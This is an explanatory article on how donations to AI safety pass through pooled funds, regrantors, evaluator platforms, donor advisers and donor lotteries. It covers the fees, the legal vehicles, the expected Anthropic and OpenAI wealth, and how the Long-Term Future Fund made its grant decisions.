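# Regranting platforms, pooled funds and donor advisers in AI-safety philanthropy

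## How money for AI safety passes through intermediaries

AI-safety philanthropy is private giving that aims to lower the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It funds technical research into how AI systems can go wrong, work on law and policy, and training for people to do both. Judging such work takes time and technical knowledge, so many donors rely on intermediaries, which are people or organizations that choose, or help choose, grants made with someone else's money.

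Intermediaries work in four main ways. A pooled fund collects money from many donors, and its managers decide the grants. A regrantor is an individual who receives a budget from donors and makes grants on their own judgment. Some platforms ask several evaluators how much the applications are worth and calculate grant sizes from their answers. A donor adviser recommends grants, but the donor makes the final decision. Organisations mix these approaches. Longview Philanthropy, for example, mainly advises wealthy donors but also runs funds whose grants its own staff decide.

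### The path of a $50,000 gift

Suppose an engineer wants to give $50,000 to AI safety but has no particular project in mind. She gives it to the Transformative AI Fund, a pooled fund for small and early-stage projects. EA Funds, a grantmaking programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, launched the fund in 2026. A fund like this is usually a budget within a charity, not a separate legal entity, so the charity receives the money. Once it does, the engineer can claim her tax deduction and no longer has legal control of the money. If she later dislikes the grants, she can stop giving but cannot get the $50,000 back.

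A researcher who has left a university post wants six months' pay to study whether AI models behave differently when they detect a test. He applies to the fund, whose managers decide by judging whether the question matters and whether he is likely to make progress on it. Someone also has to check that he is who he claims to be, that a charity may lawfully pay for this work, and that the budget makes sense. The charity then signs an agreement with him and transfers the money. EA Funds lists this administrative work among the reasons to give through a fund, since a fund with an established system for checks, payments and reporting can make each extra grant at little added cost, while a donor acting alone bears nearly the full overhead every time.

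The researcher reports to the fund, and the fund reports to its donors as a group. The Transformative AI Fund plans to publish a grants database and quarterly reports, with breakdowns by cause and grant size and explanations of representative grants. Grants that need privacy will appear only in the totals. The engineer will never find out what her own $50,000 bought, because it was pooled with other donations, but she can judge the portfolio and the people who picked it.

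Her gift is about the size of one grant in this part of the field. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which the new fund replaces, made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totalling just under $35 million, or an average of roughly $43,000 each.

If a donor gives $50,000 to fund a regrantor on Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, the platform receives the money and the regrantor alone decides where it goes. A researcher can have it within a week of that decision. Manifund publishes a write-up of each grant, so the donor can see where the regrantor's budget went. It also asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its running costs, which would be $2,500 on this gift. A donor who uses an adviser keeps control of the money until she accepts a recommendation. An adviser may not want a client of this size, however. Longview, for example, has rarely considered grants below $200,000.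 The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises the judging and combines the judgments of several evaluators, and its funder, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, provides the money.

### The legal vehicles

Of the four legal forms that come up repeatedly, the most basic is the US charity, or 501(c)(3), named after the section of the tax code that exempts it from income tax. Donors can deduct gifts to it, within limits. It must serve charitable purposes, stay out of election campaigns and limit its lobbying. The code divides these charities into private foundations and public charities. Private foundations usually hold one family's or one company's money and must pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, a minimum that doesn't apply to public charities.

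A donor-advised fund is an account inside a charity. The donor puts in cash or shares, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends where the charity should send the money. The charity has legal control but almost always follows the recommendation. These accounts matter to AI-safety funding because Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, works with providers such as Daffy to handle its employees' giving, as Pollard reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The accounts have no annual payout requirement, so a gift can be complete for tax purposes years before any working charity receives it.

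Neither form suits the researcher in the example well. The engineer could not deduct a gift made directly to him, and US law imposes a penalty tax on payments from donor-advised funds to individuals. He can avoid both problems by using a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status, usually for a percentage of the money. At a plausible fee of 8%, the sponsor would keep $4,000 of the $50,000. In exchange, he would gain access to donors who can give only to charities.

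A limited liability company (LLC) is an ordinary business entity, so donors get no charitable deduction for money they put into it, but it can give to charities, pay individuals or invest. Anthropic chose this form for the Public Benefit Fund it announced in October 2026. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company wanted the freedom to make large donations or give money directly to particular groups of people, and that it has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

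### The main funders

The table shows what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they looked likely to give in 2026, as of August 2026, with any later changes. Several of these funders also give to other causes, but the figures cover only AI safety.

| Funder | How it chooses | 2025 | 2026, expected | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Own staff | $400M | $1B | 2025 counts published grants only |
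| Longview Philanthropy | Donor adviser, plus own funds | $60M | $350M | 2026 doubles the first half-year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Combined evaluators | $35M | $30M | Middle of a planned $20–40M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Own staff | $30M | $100M | Its stated plan for 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Calls for research proposals | $10M | $20M | 2026 is an estimate |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund | $10M | no figure | $30M raised over three years, averaged |
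| Manifund | Regrantors and open listings | $6M | $6M | 2026 doubles the first half-year |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Pooled fund | $3M | closed | Weak: no recent payout report |
| OpenAI Foundation | Own staff | $0 | $250M | Guess at the AI-safety share of $1B |
| Lightcone Commons | Combined evaluators | not yet open | $20M | Estimate for its first year |
| BlueDot Impact | Own staff, fast small grants | none | $4M | Plan to grow tenfold from $400,000 |

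These numbers are rough. The columns add up to about $550 million and $1.8 billion, but some dollars appear twice. Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund has made grants through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons opened with money from Tallinn, the LTFF and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also supplies most of Coefficient Giving's budget. The totals could also be too low because they omit Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants. Longview's increase to $350 million assumes that the second half of 2026 matched an unusually strong first half.

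Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, accounted for about 70% of the 2025 total in the table. The funds open to donors of ordinary means are tiny by comparison. The LTFF's successor, for example, began with a seed grant of about $1 million. This gap would remain after any reasonable correction to these figures.

### The expected money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of the urgency in 2026 came from money that had not yet arrived. The usual reference is Nan Ransohoff's May 2026 essay *The third wave of American philanthropy*. Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that wealth from AI companies would add $37–100 billion a year to the amount donors intend to give, compared with total US charitable giving of around $600 billion a year.

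Ransohoff's estimate adds up three pools of wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held 26% of a company then worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which comes to about $90 billion if they jointly own 13% of a $900 billion company. For Anthropic's employees, whose donations of shares the company matches, Ransohoff took an outside estimate of $20–40 billion, made at a much lower valuation, and raised it to $60 billion. The total, which excludes OpenAI's employees, is roughly $370 billion, and spending 10% of it a year gives $37 billion. The upper figure assumes that both valuations double and that worried donors spend 15%.

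Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, during a market slump. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value and the Nasdaq index 17.9% between 6 October and 20 November. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 but fell below the offering price within days, closing at $81.91 on 24 November after touching $75.61, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they had recovered to $91.88 by 4 December.

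The swings are large in dollars. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, works from an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were together worth $156 billion at $95 a share. Every dollar on the share price therefore moves the total by about $1.6 billion. Even so, the slump did not undo Ransohoff's sum, which rested on a valuation of $900 billion. At its lowest price in November Anthropic was still worth well over $1.3 trillion. Repricing each part at the 4 December close gives this:

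| Source of money | May 2026 estimate | Early December 2026 | What delays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220B | $167B (value at end of 2025) | Holds company shares; no minimum payout |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $90B | $124B | Revocable; sale limits for up to a year |
| Anthropic employees, with match | $60B | $74B | Sale limits until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | not yet announced | $78B | No timetable for grants |

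Without the new fund, the December column comes to $365 billion, almost exactly Ransohoff's total, but its components have changed. The founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price, which implies a joint stake closer to 9% than 13%. The OpenAI figure is old. It comes from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and that Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts. According to the newspaper, the stake had almost certainly gained value since the filing.

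The 10% spending rate is the weaker part of the estimate. Ransohoff defends it by noting that foundations pay out 5–9% a year and donor-advised funds 20–25%. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* objects that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich gave only 1–1.5% a year, whatever they had announced. At that rate, $370 billion would yield around $4–6 billion a year. The objection applies best to the founders, whose pledges Anthropic's share prospectus describes as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Shares already inside a charity cannot become private wealth again, but the charity can hold them without spending the money, as the OpenAI Foundation has mostly done so far. It granted about $41 million in 2025. It then approved $1 billion over roughly eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million of that, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*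 (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing. That is a steep rise, but still an annual rate below 1% of its assets. The 5% rule does not require it to spend faster, because it is not a private foundation.

It is harder to say how much of the money will go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's programmes include disease research and what it calls AI resilience, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism. Critics also doubt the foundation's independence. The Chronicle of Philanthropy contrasts it with the foundations created when California's nonprofit health insurers converted in the 1990s, each of which had a board separate from the company that produced the wealth. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board and holds its fortune in OpenAI shares. Anthropic, which keeps its safety research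 in-house, also made most of its early corporate gifts to other causes: $200 million for work on AI and jobs, $150 million for fellowships at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

Anthropic's employees are probably the best remaining funding prospect for AI-safety groups, and the most likely to use intermediaries. About half of the company's roughly 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme, which matches share donations three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. TechCrunch put the participants' pledges at $23 billion before any match. That averages nearly $9 million each, more than Manifund granted in all of 2025, though the earliest employees must hold far more than the typical one. Most employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

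EA Funds concludes from the delay that early grants are worth more before the wave than after it, because large donors need established organisations to give to, and these take time to build and mostly start with a small grant. The argument also helps EA Funds raise money, and it depends on a wave that could still turn out small or slow. But Coefficient Giving reasoned the same way in global health in July 2026, when it raised its 2026 commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly to create opportunities for future donors.

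## When a donor gains by letting someone else choose

Many of the Anthropic employees who can sell shares from spring 2027 will have a lot to give but little time outside their full-time jobs to choose where. In the August 2026 essay *A Donor's Biggest Decision*, regrantorfan argues that donors should leave most of their giving decisions to professionals, for the same reason they leave surgery and plumbing to people who do it full-time. The writer is an anonymous donor whose gifts have ranged from tiny amounts to millions of dollars. The essay uses "regrantor" to mean any fund that pools donors' money and makes its own grants, so the advice mostly concerns pooled funds.

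The case for delegating depends on the delegate seeing opportunities the donor can't, judging them better, wanting nearly what the donor wants, and costing less than the improvement is worth. Strength in one of these can make up for weakness in another. For example, someone who sees ten times as many projects can find better ones with only ordinary judgment. But a large difference in aims can cancel the whole gain.

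### What a delegate sees, judges and wants

Funds have an advantage in deal flow, the possible grants that a funder gets to see. EA Funds argues that a donor working alone mostly hears about groups with communications staff and established networks, which tend to need additional money least. It concedes that some well-informed, well-connected donors may find better opportunities than a fund would recommend.

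That concession covers a fair number of people in a field this small. Tim Telleen-Lawton won a draw among donors in 2017, which gave him about $46,000 to allocate. In *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020), he says he heard of projects that larger funders had not yet reached because he lived and worked among effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and time) in the San Francisco Bay Area. A colleague told him about one of the two groups he funded. Kaufman (2024), in *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?*, adds that donors often know far more than grantmakers do about whether a founder they have met is right for the job. But a donor who knows one good project can't tell how it compares with hundreds she has never heard of. Kaufman also suspects that turning so many friendships and working relationships into funding relationships does more harm than good.

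Lightcone Commons has weakened this premise for donors with enough money, who can now see much of the field without letting someone else choose for them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform, gives participating funders access to all applications before they commit anything. He asks that they treat applicants' information as sensitive and have a substantial chance of giving at least $50,000 in the round.

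The comparison with surgery is shaky on judgment, because surgeons find out when their patients die, whereas donors may never learn that a grant achieved nothing. regrantorfan calls this weak accountability and concludes that amateurs should take extra care, which includes deferring to professionals. But professionals lack the same feedback, and years of full-time grantmaking could produce confidence without much skill if nobody finds out which grants worked. For AI safety, regrantorfan accepts part of this, saying the field has fewer regrantors than global health, more disagreement among them, and track records that are harder to assess. They also count some self-chosen grants among their most effective, though these came after years of learning about an area and made up only a fraction of the total.

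A professional can still compare each application with many others, call references and ask other funders what they know. I expect this to help more with rejecting weak proposals than with spotting the few outstanding ones.

The essay gives the premise about aims too little attention and treats good opportunities as mostly good for every donor. Donors to AI safety disagree about what kinds of work are worth funding. Some want only technical research, while others would pay for lobbying, or for work on whether AI systems can suffer. The Transformative AI Fund expects to make a small minority of its grants on that last subject. Suppose a fund spends a tenth of its money on projects that one of its donors considers worthless. Even if the fund has no conflicts of interest, the other nine-tenths must then do 11% more good per dollar than her own choices would, just to match them.

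### What exactly the donor hands over

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and had to decide how far its main donors should defer to their staff. In *Projects, People and Processes* (2017), he distinguishes three approaches, using a malaria research grant as the example. With a project-based approach, staff find and present the research, and the donor decides whether it will work. With a people-based approach, the donor picks someone she trusts and accepts that person's choice without knowing the details. With a process-based approach, she sets criteria and a procedure, such as a panel of reviewers whose scores determine the grant.

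Donor advisers mainly use the project-based approach. Karnofsky worries that this approach leads staff to recommend what they can easily justify to a less knowledgeable donor instead of what they think is best. The donor then pays for expertise but keeps much of it from shaping the recommendations. A client who approves everything her adviser suggests avoids this problem, but she is in effect trusting a person instead of judging projects.

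Regranting is designed around choosing people. Donors to pooled funds are also choosing people, even when the managers make decisions by vote. EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund instead of handing it to new managers, partly because the fund's identity depended so heavily on the people who ran it.

Platforms that combine evaluators use a formal process to turn judgments into grants, but the judgments are personal. On Lightcone Commons, funders say which evaluators they trust and how much, and evaluators don't have to follow a set rubric. This reduces one danger Karnofsky sees in process-based giving, that applicants learn to write for the criteria, but donors still have to choose whom to trust.

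Karnofsky preferred the people-based approach for hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that most grants will achieve little in the hope that a few may achieve a great deal. Committees and scoring systems tend to exclude unusual bets. But he knew of no quick, reliable way to evaluate people, and thought the only good way was to work with them for a long time, which most donors can't do. His partial answer was a "50/40/10" rule. A donor giving $100,000 would understand and like at least $50,000 of the grants, see why someone better informed might like another $40,000, and take the last $10,000 on trust, provided the possible harm is manageable.

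### What a 5% charge has to buy

Suppose a donor has $100,000 and follows an evaluator on Lightcone Commons. The platform charges 5% on top of her grants, with 2% going to the evaluator and 3% to the platform, so about $95,200 reaches projects and $4,800 goes to fees. If we ignore the value of her time, then to make up for the fees, the evaluator's choices must do 5% more good per dollar than grants she would otherwise make directly. If she would otherwise choose projects herself on the same platform, she would still pay the 3%, so the evaluator's choices would need to be only about 2% better.

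A donor's time also matters. Habryka estimates that a funder who brings an evaluator she already trusts can decide in two or three hours, plus an introductory call. Without such a person, he suggests about 10 hours for reading evaluations and watching the evaluators debate, and about 50 for choosing projects directly. These are rules of thumb from a platform owner, who has an interest in making participation look easy. But 50 hours may be too low for someone working outside the platform, who would also have to find the projects.

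To compare hours with dollars, assume that the donor could spend any time she saves on paid work and give away the earnings through the same evaluator. Compared with 50 hours of choosing for herself and paying no charge, the break-even points are:

| Value of the donor's hour | Evaluator she must first assess (10 hours) | Evaluator she already trusts (2.5 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5.0% better | 5.0% better |
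| $50 | 2.9% better | 2.6% better |
| $100 | 1.0% better | 0.2% better |
| $250 | 4.5% worse | 6.1% worse |

If the donor values her time at $125 an hour, the 40 hours she saves by using an unfamiliar evaluator are worth $5,000, and she breaks even if the evaluator chooses as well as she would. If she values her time more highly, she comes out ahead even if the evaluator chooses slightly worse.

The evaluator must be better when the gift is larger, because the charge grows with the gift while the hours stay the same. On $1 million, at the same $125 an hour, the evaluator must be about 4.5% better, unless the donor gets one of the discounts Lightcone Commons offers to large funders.

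The gain also depends on what she would otherwise have done. Few people with demanding jobs would spend 50 hours choosing where to give. Telleen-Lawton says that with his original $5,000 he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he already knew. For a donor like that, assessing an evaluator takes eight hours longer than choosing alone. If her time is worth $100 an hour, the evaluator's choice must be almost 6% better than her own to make up for those hours. But a two-hour choice is probably much easier to improve on than a 50-hour one.

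Either way, a charge of a few per cent is small compared with the likely differences in value between grants. If most early-stage projects achieve little and an occasional one achieves enough to justify the rest, as EA Funds expects, the results of two people choosing from the same applications could easily differ by far more than 5%, in either direction. The charge should therefore rarely decide whether a donor lets someone else choose. That person's judgment and whether they share the donor's aims matter more, though both are much harder to measure.

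regrantorfan's essay drew one reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. It asked whether AI could replace or supplement some of what regrantors do, since it can process large amounts of data continuously and cheaply. The commenter was building a small project of that kind. If AI tools cut the work of choosing directly from 50 hours to 20, delegating to an unfamiliar evaluator would save only 10 hours, and at $100 an hour the evaluator would have to be 4% better instead of 1%. But evaluators can use the same tools, and Lightcone Commons gives them a budget for doing so.

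### Giving directly or hiring staff

Some grants suit an individual better than a large institution. Kaufman lists projects that could embarrass a big funder, advocacy groups that would suffer from a billionaire's support, and US political candidates, who can accept only a limited amount from each person. He adds areas that Open Philanthropy stopped funding when its main donors changed their strategy, apparently including work on digital minds. Yet his own family has mostly given to funds, because he and his wife both work full-time and comparing projects properly takes a lot of effort.

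Kaufman thinks hiring someone to compare options makes sense only for people giving away extremely large amounts. A rough calculation supports him. If a grantmaker costs $200,000 a year in salary and overheads, the donor must give $4 million a year to keep that cost to 5% of grants. Sharing an evaluator is far cheaper. Habryka expects new evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours on the work before making their first recommendations, and the donor with $100,000 pays about $1,900 towards it.

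In 2024, Kaufman saw a gap for people giving roughly $20,000 to $100,000 a year, which was too little for the existing advisers. Lightcone Commons now serves the upper part of that range. Some shared processes are closed to outsiders, however. *Thoughts on my donation process* recounts how the Survival and Flourishing Fund declined a donor's offer to add money to its own.

A donor who insists on choosing may also never give at all, in which case even a mediocre delegate would be an improvement. The head of the charity GiveDirectly claims in *How to actually give money away* that most people who intend to give large amounts never do. A fundraiser has reasons to say so, but donor-advised funds do make it easy to delay.

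### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery gives one small donor, drawn at random, enough money to justify serious research. Shulman (2016) proposed the method in *Donor lotteries*, using the example of ten people who each put in $10,000. One of them then decides where the whole $100,000 goes. Each entrant has a 90% chance of someone else directing her $10,000 and a 10% chance of directing $90,000 of other people's money. The expected loss and gain are both $9,000, so they cancel. More generally, someone who puts *d* dollars into a pot of *P* dollars wins with probability *d*/*P*, so she can expect to direct (*d*/*P*) × *P* = *d* dollars, the same amount she put in.

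Donors gain from a lottery because it makes research worthwhile. Suppose 50 hours of research, worth $5,000, would make a donation do 10% more good. On a $10,000 donation, that improvement is worth $1,000, which is less than the research costs. On $100,000, it is worth $10,000, twice the cost. If ten donors each put in $10,000 and only the winner does the research, each has an expected cost of $500 and an expected gain of $1,000.

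The case for donor lotteries assumes that large grants do at least as much good per dollar as small ones. Shulman notes that a group with a budget of $50,000 would probably prefer a guaranteed $10,000 to a 10% chance of $100,000. He recommends lotteries mainly as a way to reach $50,000 to $500,000, so they offer less to a donor who already has $100,000 than to one with $5,000.

A random draw also doesn't select for skill. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2025), in *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort*, prefers EA Funds, which picks its managers for their ability. The AI researcher Neel Nanda replied that a lottery is worthwhile even if the winner chooses no better than before, because the losers save the time they would have spent deciding. The winner can also give the whole pot to EA Funds. The critic answered that a typical winner was unlikely to beat an EA Funds manager after 40 hours of research,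 and might need around 500 hours. Nanda is right that the lottery saves time, but a winner who overrates her own judgment could choose badly enough to outweigh that saving. The critic saw no evidence that winners were deferring to EA Funds, though little is known about where winners have given since 2019.

Commenters on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season*, a 2020 post, objected that when many people hand over their decisions, fewer of them examine charities for themselves, and odd but promising ideas may lose their only backer. This objection also applies to funds. Defenders of lotteries replied that several winners researching in depth would learn more than many donors making similar, shallow comparisons. Both sides agreed that a donor who knows of an unusual project that nobody else is likely to fund should support it directly.

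The larger sum made Telleen-Lawton, the first winner, look for projects whose work would change because of his money. But he took more than three years to spend it, giving $25,000 to a Czech effective altruism group in 2017 and $23,500 to a pandemic-forecasting project in 2020. Kaufman points out that the lottery's sponsor must also approve a winner's grants and may reject payments to individuals. That is a serious restriction in AI safety, where a small grant often pays one researcher's salary.

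Donor lotteries never became large. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, ran 16 of them from 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings, according to its *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025). Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno (2024) announced the last one in *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*. Twenty-one donors contributed about $109,000 towards its $200,000 pot, and a backer guaranteed the rest. Giving What We Can stopped after that draw in January 2025 and ruled lotteries out again in *Announcing our 2026 strategy*. When someone asked about a 2025 lottery, Buonanno suggested that donors could organise their own.

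Friends can get some of the same benefits without a draw by giving together. *Making large donation decisions as a person focused on direct work* describes a group that together gave about $400,000, enough to justify having two to four people do research as a side project. Giving more than $100,000 together also got them conversations with organisations that don't normally make time for small donors.

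## Pooled funds run by a committee of experts

A pooled fund combines money from donors who may not know each other, and a standing committee researches how to spend it. The best-documented example in AI safety is the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers wrote openly, and often critically, about how they worked. The fund could support anything that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, but in its last years it mostly funded work on AI risk.

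The Long-Term Future Fund began as a small volunteer operation. In 2019 and 2020 it ran three rounds a year, with about 50 applications and $450,000 in grants per round. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, let people apply at any time. Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and grants rose from 34 to 263, according to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). The acceptance rate rose from 16% to 30%.

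### From application to payment

In an August 2023 post for the Long-Term Future Fund, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh described how it evaluated applications. The chair assigned each application to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who read the proposal and some of the applicant's earlier work, often asked the applicant questions, and sometimes called references or consulted an outside expert. The investigator then scored the application from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the application passed if the average exceeded the current threshold. Parikh, who led EA Funds, later listed the remaining steps in a comment on *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund* (2024), a complaint about a sister fund. The chair reviewed the evaluation, outside advisers looked at the application, and lawyers checked that the host charity could make the grant.

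Averaging scores can work against hits-based giving, because it can reject a project that one expert loves and two find unremarkable, which is the sort of bet such a fund exists to make. If one manager gives a project +5 and two others give it +1, the average is 2.3, below every threshold the fund used between November 2022 and August 2023. In practice, averaging mattered less than the rules suggest. By 2023 the fund had so many applications that a single manager handled most of them, with Bergal, the chair, providing a second look.

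The scores were also rough. Managers mainly wanted to know whether a grant would clear the threshold, so they took little care over the exact score of an obvious acceptance or rejection. In the discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's (2023) payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, Parikh guessed that managers estimated cost-effectiveness numerically for only 5–20% of grants. Another manager described comparing each application with an imaginary grant that only just deserved funding. If the application cost three times as much, the manager asked whether it would do more good than three such grants.

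For people new to the field, managers usually offered about 70% of what they expected the applicant to earn in industry. Someone who could earn $150,000 would get about $105,000 for a full year. The managers hoped this was enough to keep good researchers from leaving for AI companies, but too little to attract people who only wanted easy money. The chair and Parikh reviewed the amounts.

The fund then published explanations of some grants, and the best of these include reasoning that a score leaves out. Oliver Habryka, who was a fund manager long before he opened Lightcone Commons, recommended $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, even though he disagreed with most of Turner's chosen directions. Turner's work had turned out better than Habryka expected, and he thought it more important to reward research that proved him partly wrong than research whose effects he could already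 predict. In another case, Parikh divided his estimate of a workshop's cost-effectiveness by four, partly because the organisation running it might have paid for it anyway.

Bergal stopped requiring these write-ups because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She also stopped requiring grantees to appear in public reports. The 2023 report covered 16 months, and 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked to be left out of it. Bergal accepted that outsiders would learn less from the fund, but thought the change brought in better applicants.

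One manager suggested letting donors earmark their gifts for public grants. A commenter objected that this would change nothing, since the fund could pay for the private grants with everyone else's money. The manager replied that earmarking would start to matter well before every donor did it. If private grants take 10% of the budget and donors earmark 80% of the money for public ones, half of the remaining 20% has to go to private grants, and the donors who gave that 20% may not like this either.

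### What a higher or lower threshold changes

The threshold depended on how much money the fund had. To show donors how this worked, Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs from the top to see which ones each budget would cover. He and Zhang drew applications at random from each band, and Zhang combined them into fictional but representative grants.

| Money for six months | Score needed | A grant the fund would add at this level |
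|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | A year for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new ways AI models fail ($55,000) |
| $1M | above 2.9 | A year for a machine-learning PhD to develop a new method of interpreting models ($120,000) |
| $5M | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD, whose earlier grant had produced little, to try a different research area ($85,000) |
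| $10M | below 2.0 | Travel for a student to present a paper that the managers don't think matters much ($2,000) |

A donor who adds $50,000 to a fund that already has $5 million pays for work that falls between the third and fourth rows. The work in the first two rows would have been funded anyway. Zhang and Parikh published the list because donors often think they are paying for a charity's average work, or even its best.

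The quality of the applications falls slowly at first. The master's graduate has a weaker record than the applicants above, but has a senior researcher to work with. The next applicant has already had one grant and done little with it, and by the last row the managers don't believe in the research. It is unclear how much good is lost at each step, because the scores don't measure it. The examples also leave out most of what managers knew about each applicant, which strongly influenced real decisions.

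Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted several months' pay for independent research. The applicant showed interest and above-average ability but nothing exceptional, and the managers didn't find the proposal compelling. Such an application would have narrowly passed before November 2022, when the threshold was 2.0, but narrowly failed at 2.5.

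The Long-Term Future Fund raised its rating threshold for grants after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to the field, collapsed in November 2022. Of the grants made earlier that year, 28% would not have met the new threshold. By August 2023 the threshold was 2.9, and the fund had put on hold about 40% of the applications that met its earlier threshold, starting with the lowest-rated. One of the most promising applications it later turned down was for about $25,000 to continue work on a chess language model, partly to make the model's behaviour less aggressive.

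The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) reopened applications for two weeks when an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived. It held money back for months at most, because its managers thought donors could better judge when to spend and could earn more on the money in the meantime. This policy made the fund simple for donors to understand, but it also meant that an unchanged project could win a grant one year and be rejected the next, depending on how much money the fund had.

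### Managers with other jobs

Most managers spent three to ten hours a week on the fund. The rest of the time they ran organisations or did research, often in AI safety. Parikh defends the use of part-time managers in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). He thinks full-time grantmakers have too little contact with technical work or the reality of building an organisation to develop deep views, and so struggle to back promising ideas that other people look down on, or to change course quickly when the field does. Zhang, who opened a question session in September 2023, argued similarly there that the next chair would need a deep technical background so that mediocre scientists didn't end up setting the research agenda.

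The Turner grant supports this view. Habryka had to know the research well to recognise good work in a direction he expected to be fruitless. A generalist might have rejected the grant or trusted Turner's reputation. But this is only one grant, and the managers chose which grants to write about at length.

The drawbacks are easier to document, including how little staff time each application received. Habryka estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours, that comes to around three hours for each of 878 applications, including interviews, voting and correspondence. Few applications could be dealt with in minutes. Parikh counted fewer than 10% as obvious rejections in one month of 2024. By comparison, Habryka thought a team at Open Philanthropy made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff,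 though its grants were generally much larger.

Three hours may be enough to decide on a few months' pay for one researcher, but not to oversee a growing organisation. In a question session with the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), Habryka said the fund couldn't evaluate a group well enough to justify giving it $1 million, or even $500,000, every year. Successful projects therefore had to find another funder as they grew. Another manager wanted the fund to take on larger grants but said each additional committee member made coordination harder.

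Managers also kept leaving to focus on their main work, and replacements were hard to find. Bergal admitted she was a poor recruiter, because she wasn't convinced that people doing good research should take the job. As applications increased, the managers discussed them less. She described this as a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". This undermines much of the case for a committee of experts, because its members can correct one another only if they discuss the applications.

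A former manager replied to Bergal that the fund should hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. In this person's experience, managers had considerable power but little training or support, and the money moved mainly within existing social circles. The former manager's recommendation is nearly the opposite of what Parikh defended three years later.

### Complaints about waiting

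Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of applicants heard back within 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because some people waited far longer. Ryan Carey complained in the September 2023 session that the website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically within four, when the average was about two months. Applicants might then have to send several emails to find out what was happening. He wrote that if the fund couldn't manage the basics, people seeking an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

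Zhang agreed that the delays were bad and promised to correct the website. Parikh thought the criticism unfair because he had heard similar complaints about the other main funders, and Habryka blamed a roughly fivefold rise in applications over one to two years. Someone with long experience of nonprofit fundraising guessed that most foundations take three to six months. The fund was therefore probably faster than most foundations, but it still missed the timelines it had given applicants, who had planned around them.

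JJ Hepburn's organisation, AI Safety Support, which helped people working in the field, ran out of money while waiting for the fund's decision. Another donor could have paid for a year of its work but hesitated, assuming the delay meant the fund had found a problem. Hepburn learned only after announcing the closure that the fund was short of money and would already have rejected the application if it had fallen below the usual standard. If the fund had disclosed this earlier, Hepburn could have told the other donor.

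Hepburn argues that certainty matters more to applicants than speed, so that an answer after 85 days when they expected 90 is better than one after 35 days when they expected 30. Publishing average waiting times doesn't help much, because an applicant who has waited longer than average still doesn't know whether to send a reminder or look for another job. Hepburn would return to fixed rounds in which applications and donations close on the same day. Managers would then know their budget, could rank the applicants, and would have no reason to delay a decision in case more money or a better project turned up.

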